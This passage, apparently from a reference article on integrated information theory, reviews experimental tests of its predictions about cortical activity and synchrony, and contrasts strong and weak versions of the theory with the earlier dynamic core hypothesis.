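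IIT also predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last for as long as the image was shown. Of 657 electrodes there, 25 showed this pattern, which was enough to pass the agreed test. But information about which way a face was pointing faded within about half a second, although people presumably kept seeing its direction.

The third prediction came closest to testing integration. IIT's supporters reasoned that if early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects belong to one complex, their activity should synchronise at high frequencies for as long as people see the image. The implanted electrodes showed only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies. Ferrante and colleagues call this the most direct challenge to IIT. Only 12 of the electrodes were in early visual areas, so they could have missed the predicted synchrony. Magnetic recordings, which don't depend on where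 surgeons place electrodes, didn't show it either, though they locate activity less precisely.

According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction survived intact. IIT's failure counts against a particular claim about how the cortex achieves integration. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters could change that claim and keep the mathematics. The experiment is also poor evidence about phenomenal unity, because it used one image at a time and didn't compare unified experience with divided experience. Synchrony between areas that process a face has more to do with how the face's features combine than with whether seeing the face is unified with hearing a song.

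A later trial will test similar predictions in macaques and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe the design but report no results in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They plan to record from individual neurons and interfere with the prefrontal cortex while the animals see or hear something. IIT predicts that sensory areas and areas further back will still carry information about what the animals saw or heard. A positive result would support IIT's claim about location, but also other theories that emphasise sensory areas.

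Another project, INTREPID, tests whether connections shape experience even without a difference in activity. This matters for IIT because φs depends on what units could do to one another. Tononi and Boly cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the corresponding parts of the cortex. Afterwards, two other spots that were further apart seemed closer together than before. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of the related prediction that differences in connectivity distort the space people see. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues reported in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (December 2025) that data collection was under way for another INTREPID experiment, about which IIT makes only a tentative prediction. A distortion of space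 would support IIT's account of what experiences are like, but wouldn't show that an irreducible system is what makes an experience whole.

### Integration as a correlate

Barrett and colleagues recommend distinguishing between strong and weak IIT. Strong IIT identifies every experience, in any possible system, with the quantities the theory defines. Weak IIT is the search for measurable features of brain activity that accompany consciousness in particular experiments and help to explain it. The results from the complexity index fit both versions, and weak IIT doesn't require the claim that an experience is identical to a causal structure.

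Weak IIT resembles the *dynamic core hypothesis*, from which IIT developed. Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed the hypothesis in the late 1990s. They observed that each experience is a whole and is also one of a vast number that a person could have had, and they suggested that the brain activity behind experience should have corresponding features. A network whose neurons all fired in unison would be integrated but would have very few states, while one whose neurons all fired independently would have a great many states but no integration. Tononi and Edelman's measure, dynamical complexity, is highest when a network combines integration with variety. They didn't claim that such activity was sufficient for consciousness; that claim came with the first version of IIT in 2004.

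In the dispute about unity, weak IIT requires only that integration in the brain correlate with unified experience. It doesn't depend on exclusion, so it can allow partial unity if the evidence supports it. It also doesn't require one experience to become two at an exact value of φs. In the driving study, the measured integration between two brain networks fell to zero when people listened to the radio. Under weak IIT, that drop could be a sign of divided experience, but only if researchers had already found that similar drops accompanied divided experience in other cases.

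Such cases are hard to find. Researchers can check the complexity index against what people say when they wake up, because someone who has been dreaming can often report it. They have no comparable way to check a measure of unity, since a person whose experience was divided might sincerely report that it was whole.
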